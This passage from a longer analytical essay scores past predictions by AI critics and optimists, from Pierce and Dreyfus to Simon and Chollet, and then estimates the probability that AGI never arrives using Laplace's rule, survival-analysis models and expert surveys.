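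Programs passed Pierce's barrier in 1997 if taking dictation in general English is enough. By a stricter standard, they passed it in 2017, when they came close to professional transcribers on telephone calls. The date for Bar-Hillel's barrier is the first year in which human translators led in none of the language pairs that Kim and colleagues reviewed, and it applies only to general text in widely used languages.

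Lighthill was partly right about handwriting, because machines could read digits and addresses before 2000 but not letters and diaries. The arrival of the general learning system he doubted is harder to date. By 2020, GPT-3 had learned a large store of knowledge without anyone entering the facts, but its weights stopped changing when its training ended. If Lighthill meant a system that keeps learning in use, that barrier has partly fallen.

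Chollet's five years are counted from when he published his puzzles. By June 2024 he was using them to argue against larger language models, and AI beat them six months later.

### How each kind of claim fared

Timing claims were the most accurate, with four of the seven right, one partly right and two wrong. Of the six method claims, two have held so far, three have failed and one is open. Of the five in-principle claims, three have already failed, one is open and one is untestable. No in-principle claim could be scored as right, because a machine might always succeed later.

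Critics were right about methods when they identified what a known method lacked. Dreyfus said hand-written rules would not capture context, and Chollet said scale alone would not let language models deal with novelty. Critics were wrong when they assumed a task required a much broader ability. Pierce thought transcribing speech required a native speaker's intelligence, Hofstadter thought championship chess required general intelligence, and LeCun thought knowledge about tables required learning from more than text. In each case, a machine did the task without the broader ability. Critics know a good deal about how people do a task, but they can infer little from that about the minimum a machine needs to do it.

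Six of the twelve fallen barriers lasted 21 years or less, and the other six lasted between 28 and 64 years. Two of the four barriers named after 2018 have fallen, one in five years and the other in less than one. Only one of the thirteen older barriers fell in its first seven years. The comparison is limited to seven years because a barrier named in 2019 that has already fallen cannot have lasted longer.

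This is some evidence of faster progress, but four claims are very few, and they differ a lot in scope. LeCun's was about a single everyday fact. The two that still stand are far broader, and Wolf made his as recently as March 2025.

### The optimists under the same rule

Muehlhauser consulted the original texts of many early predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, though he thinks people often exaggerate how much hype there was. The table scores some forecasts he collected, Simon's four from 1957, and those Lighthill received by letter.

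| Optimist | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | Important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably 1996 |
| Simon, 1957 | Music of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Arguably the 1990s |
| Simon, 1957 | Most theories in psychology take the form of programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Has not happened |
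| I. J. Good, a mathematician, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Did not happen by then |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few parts of the intellect beyond machines | "Within a generation" | Did not happen by then |
| Lighthill's correspondents, 1972 | All-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge | 1980s | Did not happen by then |
| Lighthill's correspondents, 1972 | Machine intelligence beyond human intelligence | 2000 | Did not happen by then |

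None of Simon's predictions came true on time. For music, the best early case is a program by the composer David Cope. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard its imitation of Bach alongside a genuine piece and took the imitation for the real one. Counting this as a success is lenient, because Simon had specified critics as the judges and had not said that imitations would count. On psychology, Lighthill reported in 1973 that computer models had helped researchers discard theories that could not work, but had brought "no sudden breakthrough".

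Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be technically capable of every job by 1980 was wrong. Muehlhauser defends it by quoting its context, in which Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. But a comparative advantage only means that machines would outperform people by less at those jobs than at others.

The table leaves out the most notorious forecast. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found enough errors in the article to doubt the quotation. In 1977 McCarthy made a safer forecast of five to 500 years, which probably can't be proved wrong in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

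The researchers who wrote to Lighthill were more optimistic than most of their colleagues, though they offered their dates only as possibilities. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said in more than 50 years. No such system existed by 2022, so only the last group can still be right.

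Some optimists also claimed successes that machines had not yet achieved. Dreyfus records that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told philosophers in 1959 that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. At the time, the chess program that had inspired much of this confidence was losing the few games it played.

### Ten, thirty and fifty years later

Over the first ten years, the critics were much more accurate than the optimists. Machines had overcome only one of the thirteen testable barriers named before 2018, and none of Simon's four forecasts had come true by 1967. After thirty years, machines had overcome four of the twelve barriers that were at least that old, but still none of Simon's forecasts had come true by 1987. After fifty years, however, machines had overcome six of the eleven oldest barriers. By 2007, Simon's forecast of a computer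 chess champion had come true, and arguably so had his forecasts about a theorem and music.

The critics predicted the next decade more accurately, but Simon was right more often about whether machines would ever do these tasks. He and his colleagues were less accurate about general intelligence, since every date they gave before 2000 passed without machines achieving it.

Critics deserve more credit for predicting which tasks machines would master first than for saying machines would fail at everything, since a blanket denial can easily hold up for ten years. Dreyfus did predict an order, and machines mastered simple formal problems, then chess and Go, then ordinary language, roughly as he expected. His ranking was useful even though he was wrong about where progress would stop.

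### What other assessments found

Armstrong and colleagues came to a similar view of Dreyfus in 2014. They assessed five famous predictions by how each should have looked to someone who did not know what came next. They classed Dreyfus as an "intelligent outsider" with no particular expertise in the field, but judged that he was often right, and for the right reasons, about ambiguity, context and the pattern of early success followed by disappointment. They thought he went wrong by pushing his conclusions to extremes and by not foreseeing that researchers would develop new methods.

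Armstrong and colleagues compared Hubert Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon. The organisers wrote in their proposal that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought this should have looked like the most reliable forecast available, since it came from leading experts with a careful plan, but it turned out to be very wrong. They concluded only that the experts of 1965 should have been less certain, not that outsiders are usually right.

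Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but when he read Dreyfus's 1965 paper, he found its criticisms largely correct. He admitted that he could not know whether they would have persuaded him without hindsight. He was less impressed by Mortimer Taube, a librarian who had attacked the field in 1961 with an argument from Gödel's theorem and the claim that computers lack intuition. Taube did little to show why a computer could not have something like intuition.

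Muehlhauser also reads Dreyfus's "digital computer" as shorthand for a computer programmed with hand-written rules. On that reading, Dreyfus's broad claim about language no longer counts as a failure. But Dreyfus ended the paper by recommending "non-digital automata" for the long run, which makes little sense if he objected only to a style of programming.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have a poor record, whoever makes them. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 of them, published between 1950 and 2012. The predicted dates showed no sign of converging, and experts' dates were as scattered as everyone else's. Over a third of the forecasts predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The sample is not very representative, though. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three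 groups: the field's founders, a circle of futurists in the 1990s and the subjects of one series of interviews.

Narrower forecasts have done better. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. In 42 per cent of their assessments, the volunteers rated a statement true or weakly true, which the researchers considered impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil himself had judged 102 of 108 predictions correct.

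That gap is a reason for caution about forecasters who grade their own predictions. The annual State of AI Report does this openly, counting 33 of its 69 year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as true and another 13 as partly true. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach specific milestones. By the time of the article, events had fallen outside their 90 per cent ranges only once, because machines still could not beat people at the video game Angry Birds. Wide ranges make such a record easier to achieve, and the article also casts doubt on the experts, citing a second survey six years later.

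### The AI effect

Optimists often complain that their successes never count because critics change the definition of intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines this "AI effect" as assuming that a task needs intelligence while machines fail at it, then deciding that it does not once they succeed. The paper argues that Turing anticipated this. He wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict, so experts, who know how a program works, would tend to dismiss its intelligence.

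The charge is true of some critics, but it doesn't change the number of barriers that have fallen. Bar-Hillel's barrier fell when machines met his standard for translation, whether or not anyone still thinks translation takes intelligence.

The critics can also reasonably reply that people may discover that a task was a poor sign of general ability. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) sets out both views, and suggests that new tests may reflect a better understanding of intelligence. Arithmetic is a clear example. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) points out that people value flawless calculation less now that calculators do it, and that Turing expected it to give a machine away. The Dartmouth organisers would have done well to give arithmetic less weight sooner. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers were overconfident partly because computers already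 did mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so ordinary English looked no harder.

Critics and optimists made the same mistake about chess. Muehlhauser quotes a history of AI on the field's early researchers, who believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". Hofstadter, a critic, believed something close to this. The evidence refuted the hypothesis, and both he and the optimists had to drop it.

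When critics dismiss a task that a machine has mastered, we can look at what else the machine can do to judge whether they have discovered something about the task or are making an excuse. A person who plays chess well can also hold a conversation and learn checkers, so chess skill in a person is a sign of other abilities. Deep Blue could do neither, so its victory was good evidence that chess skill is a much weaker sign of those abilities in a machine. If a machine can do most of the other things too, a critic who still dismisses the task is probably making an excuse.

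The date of an objection also helps show whether the critic raised it only after a machine had succeeded. Lighthill wrote in 1973 that in computer chess "the intelligence contribution is human", well before Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov in 1997.

By these standards, open conversation is harder to dismiss than chess. Language models that converse well can also translate, write programs and solve olympiad problems, which is roughly what people once expected of a machine that could talk. Critics can still point out that the models are much worse at controlling a robot arm, and that many of them would advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Those are fair objections to calling the models generally intelligent, but they do not show that conversation was trivial.

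Optimists can make the opposite mistake of assuming that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent machine. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, quoted by Muehlhauser, called this the "first-step fallacy". The remedy is the same. People could have tried Winograd's program on a second subject before treating its conversation about toy blocks as a step towards talking about everything.

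## How much probability should the record leave on AGI never arriving?

Machines have now done twelve of the things that well-known critics said they could not, and forecasters should take that into account when they judge how likely it is that AGI will never arrive. Success at one task may still be no step towards general intelligence, as Winograd's toy blocks showed. A forecaster's never-mass is the probability they give to AGI never arriving. It does not include delay, so someone who expects AGI in 2300 may have a never-mass of zero.

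### Five routes to never

AGI might never arrive for any of these reasons:

1. General intelligence is impossible for any machine.
2. It is possible, but people never find a way to build it with the computing power, data and money they can get.
3. People could build it but choose not to, or ban it, and never change their minds.
4. A war, an epidemic or some other catastrophe ends the research, and nobody ever resumes it.
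5. Machines reach the required level, but people never agree that they have.

Machines' success at tasks critics had declared beyond them is mostly evidence about whether people can build AGI in practice. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to keep machines from conversing about the wider world, and now that they can, there is one less reason to expect people to fail at building AGI. These successes are weaker evidence about whether AGI is impossible in principle, because only two of the impossibility arguments examined earlier would keep computers from AGI by any method, and both allow a computer to play chess or translate a newspaper.

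The money now going into AI does not rule out failure either, because a search can be worth continuing at every stage and still never succeed. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) describe a researcher who can pay for several projects, of which at most one will work. They show that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, and that there is some probability it never will.

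To prevent AGI, a ban would have to hold permanently in every country, because a fifty-year ban would only delay it. Progress on other barriers could make a ban more likely, since people have more reason to prohibit a machine that works. A catastrophe would likewise have to end the research for good, not set it back by a few centuries.

Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived matters because some forecasts depend on what people will agree about, even though such disagreement isn't a failure of machines. Astra solved nearly all of ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI. Unless someone fixes a standard in advance, as Bar-Hillel did for translation, the argument could continue indefinitely.

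### Counting barriers with Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple way to turn a record into a probability. Suppose that *s* out of *n* attempts have succeeded, and that before the first attempt every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is then

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. Someone who knew only that the sun had risen on each of three days would put the probability that it rises on the fourth at 4/5. The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of successes never produces certainty.

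Of the eighteen claims in the earlier table, leave out Searle's, which no performance could test, and the three barriers that have partly fallen. Twelve of the remaining fourteen have fallen, so the probability that the next one falls is 13/16, or 0.81. But AGI needs every remaining barrier to fall. If there are five, the probability that they all do is

13/16 × 14/17 × 15/18 × 16/19 × 17/20 = 0.40

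The factors rise slightly because each new success would improve the record. Other ways of counting give lower figures:

| How to count | Fallen | Total | Next one falls | Next five all fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the partly fallen barriers | 12 | 14 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Count each of them as half fallen | 13.5 | 17 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Count them as standing | 12 | 17 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Leave them out and count one success per method | 5 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

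The last row groups barriers that fell to the same method. Search overcame three barriers in chess, and programs that look for the best-fitting sequence of words overcame two in speech. Language models overcame five: professional-level translation, handwriting, general knowledge, the ARC puzzles and the pushed table. Go and ALPAC's barrier each fell to a different method. If the twelve successes count as only five, they are weaker evidence that the next barrier will fall.

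The rule's 0.40 estimates how often barriers of this kind had fallen by 2026. It does not mean that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of never arriving, because a barrier that is standing now may fall in 2040. One of the two standing barriers is AGI itself, which is what we are trying to forecast, and leaving it out raises the estimate to 0.53. But people are more likely to remember famous claims that failed than modest warnings that came true, so the true share of barriers that have fallen is probably lower than the table suggests.

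The number of remaining barriers is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how to count them. If a critic divides the remaining work into twenty barriers instead of five, the 0.40 falls to 0.07, even though nothing about machines has changed. If one method would overcome them all, they are closer to a single barrier, and the figure is closer to 0.81.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, avoids most of this problem. Davidson first set the probability of AGI arriving within a hundred years of the field's start in 1956, then divided the task of building it into separate hurdles. In his central case, one hurdle gave a 4.2 per cent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, and a hundred hurdles gave 6.9 per cent. He assumed that finding some hurdles easy is no evidence about the rest, which he admitted is fairly unrealistic. Laplace's rule assumes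 the opposite, that every barrier comes from the same pool.

Davidson also tried Laplace's rule with years in place of barriers, treating each year without AGI as a failed attempt. That gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, which he thought too high, because the rule implies that researchers had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year. The rule also leaves no probability on AGI never arriving if attempts continue for ever, because it gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero. A forecaster who thinks AGI might be impossible has to add that possibility separately.

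### What waiting does to the never-mass

Suppose a forecaster begins with a never-mass of *p*. For the case where AGI does arrive, let *S*(*t*) be the probability that it takes longer than *t* years. If *t* years pass without AGI, the never-mass becomes

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *S*(*t*))

If a forecaster initially gave AGI a 10% chance of never arriving (*p* = 0.10), and a 50% chance of arriving by now if it ever would, then *S* = 0.5. Because AGI has not arrived, the probability that it never will rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5), or about 0.18.

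*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function in a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explains the same calculation with a lost letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is somewhere else has risen from 20 to 67 per cent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has also risen, from 10 to 33 per cent. Similarly, someone waiting for AGI could, without contradiction, come to think it both less likely ever to arrive and more likely to arrive next year.

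That works for the desk because it has exactly eight drawers. Nobody knows how many there are in AI research, so the effect of waiting depends on how soon the forecaster expected success. Davidson began with a 20 per cent weight on AGI being impossible and worked out what it should have become by 2020:

| Chance of AGI in 1956, if it is possible | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% |
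| 1 in 300 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |

Starting from Laplace's even chance of AGI in the first year would push the probability that AGI is impossible above 90 per cent. Davidson took the size of these jumps as a reason to reject high starting chances, not to conclude that AGI is probably impossible. That seems right. When Simon's date of 1980 passed, it was sensible to conclude mainly that he had misjudged the difficulty, and only to a much smaller extent that AGI was impossible.

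The same point applies to anyone who is unsure about the schedule. Someone who began with equal weight on starting chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would, by 2020, have only 7 per cent of the weight on 1 in 10 and 56 per cent on 1 in 1,000. For this person, *S* was about 0.55 in 2020, so a 0.20 probability that AGI never arrives would have grown to 0.31. Davidson adds that the wait matters much less if serious work on AGI began only when computers became powerful enough, perhaps around 2000, because most of the years without AGI would then not count.

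### What the fallen barriers do to it

The probability that AGI will never arrive rises as time passes without it, but falls as machines do things critics said they couldn't. Suppose a forecaster puts this probability at 0.20, or odds of one to four. If the record of such achievements is four times as likely when AGI is attainable as when it isn't, the odds become one to sixteen, and the probability falls to about 0.06.

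The factor of four is only an illustration. Justifying it requires showing that people who thought AGI unattainable had good reason to expect a different record. Dreyfus expected one, because he thought the boundary might be near and placed chess and ordinary language largely beyond it. A factor of four is modest against his view. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can do narrow tasks well, so machine success at chess, Go or handwriting is about as likely on their view as on their opponents'. The factor for those tasks is therefore close to one.

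A single system that succeeds at many different tasks is better evidence against Landgrebe and Smith. If general intelligence were unattainable, one might expect each task to need its own program, as it did until about 2020. A single language model can now do many of them. Defenders can answer that these tasks all share the same convenient form, text or something close to it.

Counting related successes as independent would exaggerate the effect. If five methods are each 1.32 times as likely to succeed if AGI is attainable as if it is not, their combined factor is about four. Applying the same 1.32 to all twelve fallen barriers gives a factor of 28, which lowers the probability that AGI never arrives from 0.20 to below 0.01. Most of that drop would come from counting the success of language models five times.

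Fallen barriers also reduce only part of the probability that AGI never arrives. If AGI is attainable but a ban or catastrophe prevents it, we would expect to see the same barriers fall. Suppose the 0.20 consists of 0.12 for technical reasons (AGI is impossible or there is no practical way to build it) and 0.08 for bans and catastrophes. After renormalizing, the factor of four reduces the technical part to about 0.03 but leaves the rest at about 0.09. The total is about 0.12, twice the figure from the simpler calculation.

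With *S* = 0.5 and a factor of four, waiting doubles the odds that AGI never arrives, and the factor then divides them by four. If all of the probability that AGI never arrives comes from technical barriers, it falls from 0.20 to 0.11. The two effects cancel when the factor is two.

### Late or never?

A claim that machines will never do something can be refuted but never confirmed, because a machine might still do it later. Suppose critics make ten such claims, of which five are true. A century later, five might be refuted and five still open. Anyone who counted only the settled cases would conclude that the critics had been wrong every time. In the earlier table, three of the five in-principle claims have failed and none has been confirmed, which is what we would expect whether or not the open ones are true.

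Statisticians call an observation censored when it stops before the event has happened. Medical researchers have this problem when they want to know how many patients are cured and will never relapse. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes models that divide patients into a cured group and a group that will eventually relapse. These models use the same formula as the never-mass, with cure in place of never. If the study ends too soon, a patient who is still well may be cured or may relapse next year, and researchers cannot tell which from the data.

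Researchers look for a flat stretch at the end of the survival curve, where events have stopped although people are still under observation. In a leukaemia trial that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined, observation lasted about seven years, and no events occurred for more than a year before it ended. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling and a cured group was impossible to identify. They also cite a study of six cancer trials in which early estimates of average survival were sometimes much higher or lower than later ones.

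The survival curve for the barriers does not level off. The standard way to draw such a curve, the Kaplan–Meier method, is to multiply together the proportions that survive each event, counting only cases still under observation. For the seventeen testable claims, with partly fallen barriers counted as standing, this gives an estimate that 27 per cent last more than 51 years. The curve drops to zero at 64 years because Bar-Hillel's barrier, the only one observed for that long, fell. Neither 27 per cent nor zero is a good estimate of the share of barriers that will never fall.

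AGI is harder still, because there is only one case and its event has not happened. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) explains that researchers can estimate the cured share reliably only when nearly everyone who will ever have the event has had it. One test in the tutorial requires *S* to be less than 5 per cent of the overall probability that the event has not happened. A forecaster with a never-mass of 0.20 would have to wait until *S* fell to about 0.01. By then, 99 per cent of the probability the forecaster had placed on arrival dates would be on dates that had passed.

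So for now, we can use the data only to adjust an estimate of the probability that AGI never arrives. The initial estimate has to come from another source, such as arguments about what machines can do or the opinions of people who know the field.

### What experts and models say

Expert surveys give very different figures depending on the question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 and unpublished votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth. BioEdge (2025) describes a survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who asked members of an American AI association about superintelligence, a higher standard than AGI. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

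| Survey | What respondents had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 2006 | When machines will "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 41% chose "never" |
| Dartmouth, 2006 | When people will understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 14% chose "never" |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | When a machine will have a 10, 50 and 90% chance of being able to do most professions as well as a typical human | 1.2, 4.1 and 16.5% ticked "never" |
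| Etzioni | When superintelligence will arrive | About 25% said "never" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Median probability 80% |

Attendees at the same conference were asked the two Dartmouth questions on the same day, and the share answering "never" differed by a factor of three. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" could include consciousness or a sense of humour, and someone might think machines will never have these but still expect them to do every job. Respondents could also choose only one answer, so a person who thought "never" was slightly more likely than any other answer counted the same as one who was certain.

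In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5 per cent is the share of respondents who ticked "never" for a 90 per cent chance of AGI, not the probability they gave to AGI never arriving. Ticking "never" there implies a probability above 10 per cent that AGI never arrives. Ticking it for a 50 per cent chance implies a probability above 50 per cent, and ticking it for a 10 per cent chance implies one above 90 per cent. If all 170 respondents answered consistently, the average probability they gave to AGI never arriving was between 4 and 18 per cent.

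Some respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey probably did not mean their answers literally. On an earlier question about which research approaches might contribute, 17.8 per cent ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should have ticked "never" for all three probabilities, but only two people ticked it for the lowest. Fewer than a third of those invited responded, and two of the four groups surveyed came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise.

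Respondents also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That assumption excludes catastrophes and arguably a worldwide ban, so the answers cover only part of the probability that AGI never arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute attached no such condition to its forecast, which came from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

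The remaining 20 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the probability that AGI never arrives than an estimate of it. It also includes cases where AGI arrives in 2110, a government keeps the system secret, the system costs ten times as much as a person, or a panel cannot agree. The definition leaves out physical work, so a system could count as AGI even if robots were still clumsy.

The experts also estimated when the agreement would come if it came before 2100. The median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Putting these figures into the formula shows how a forecaster who held all of them should react to a long wait:

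| If there is no agreement by | *S* | Probability of none before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 1 | 0.20 |
| 2039 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2050 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2065 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Even if AGI had not arrived by 2050, such a forecaster should still think it twice as likely as not to come by the end of the century. (These are medians from separate questions, so perhaps nobody on the panel held exactly this set of views.)

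Forecasting models usually include some probability that efforts to build AGI will fail. Davidson's starting weight on AGI being impossible is 10 per cent in his central estimate and 20 per cent in his most pessimistic one. Some of that weight covers the chance that AGI is possible but so difficult, with so many independent parts, that a century of work would almost certainly not be enough.

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with brains, human lifetimes and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. According to Epoch AI, she put 90 per cent of her probability on these comparisons and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. That 10 per cent is not strictly the probability that such an AI never arrives, because people might eventually afford more computing than any of her comparisons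 suggest.

Davidson and Cotra both arrived at about 10 per cent, but their agreement is weak evidence for that number. Davidson writes that he set his weights by intuition, and 10 per cent is a natural choice for anyone who wants to allow for being wrong without letting that possibility dominate the result.

### The case for a very small figure

The best reason to put the probability that AGI never arrives at one or two per cent is that general intelligence already exists. Evolution produced it in a physical object without any plan, so anyone who thinks machines can't have it has to explain what a brain does that nothing built by people could do. None of the arguments examined earlier established that a brain does any such thing.

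"Never" is also a strong claim, because it would be false if even one group succeeded once, in any country or century, by a method that may not exist yet. Critics have usually been right about the next ten years but often wrong about the next fifty, mainly because they assumed that nobody would find another method. Anyone who gives "never" more than a few per cent is making the same assumption about all future time.

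The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that people can build it at a price anyone would pay, and both Davidson's definition and the panel's include price. Unlimited time also doesn't help if the research stops, and a single ban or catastrophe would be enough to stop it forever if the effects were permanent.

### The case for a substantial figure

Those who would give AGI a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never arriving can point out that confident researchers have been surprised before. A respondent in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of remarks on Müller and Bostrom's survey, compared AI with David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935 because Gödel's theorem had come in between. The respondent did not think the theorem itself prevents AI, but took it as a warning that research which looks unstoppable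 can meet an obstacle "from an unexpected direction".

The comparison with Gödel's theorem is a fair warning against overconfidence, but as far as anyone has shown, the theorem limits human mathematicians too. It ended the hope of a complete method, but machines can still prove theorems. A discovery that kept machines below human level forever would have to limit machines without limiting brains in the same way.

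A better argument for leaving some probability on AGI never arriving is that the tasks machines still can't do may differ from those they have mastered. Most of the mastered tasks had a clear measure of success or a huge supply of human examples, and often both. Choosing a worthwhile research question has neither, and the question's value may take years to become clear. If progress depends on having at least one of these, the record of past successes is a poor guide to tasks that have neither. This is a good reason to expect slower progress, but a much weaker reason to think nobody will ever find a substitute for them.

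The remaining argument is that people may prevent AGI, deliberately or by accident. The optimists' usual evidence does not weaken this argument, because more capable machines, if they affect the chances at all, make a permanent ban or a disaster more likely.

### What the extreme figures require

Someone who starts with a 10 to 20 per cent probability that AGI never arrives for technical reasons, accepts a factor of four for the fallen barriers, and sets *S* between 0.5 and 1 should end up between 3 and 11 per cent. Both the starting figure and the factor are matters of judgement, but readers can use the formula to see which values would give a much higher or lower result.

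To lower the probability that AGI never arrives from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent, with no adjustment for waiting, the record would have to be 250 times as likely if AGI is attainable as if it is not. A dozen overlapping successes, at tasks that critics chose for many different reasons, cannot support that. A forecaster who holds such a low figure must have started close to it because of the argument from the brain. To raise the probability from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, when the record favours attainability by a factor of four, *S* would have to be about 0.06. The forecaster would have to have been almost certain that AGI would have arrived by now if it was possible. The optimists of the 1960s believed that, but few critics ever did.

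Bans and catastrophes could also prevent AGI, which adds to the probability that it never arrives. A forecaster who gives them 5 per cent, for example, would have a total of roughly 8 to 16 per cent, and would have to defend that 5 per cent with evidence about politics, war and disease.
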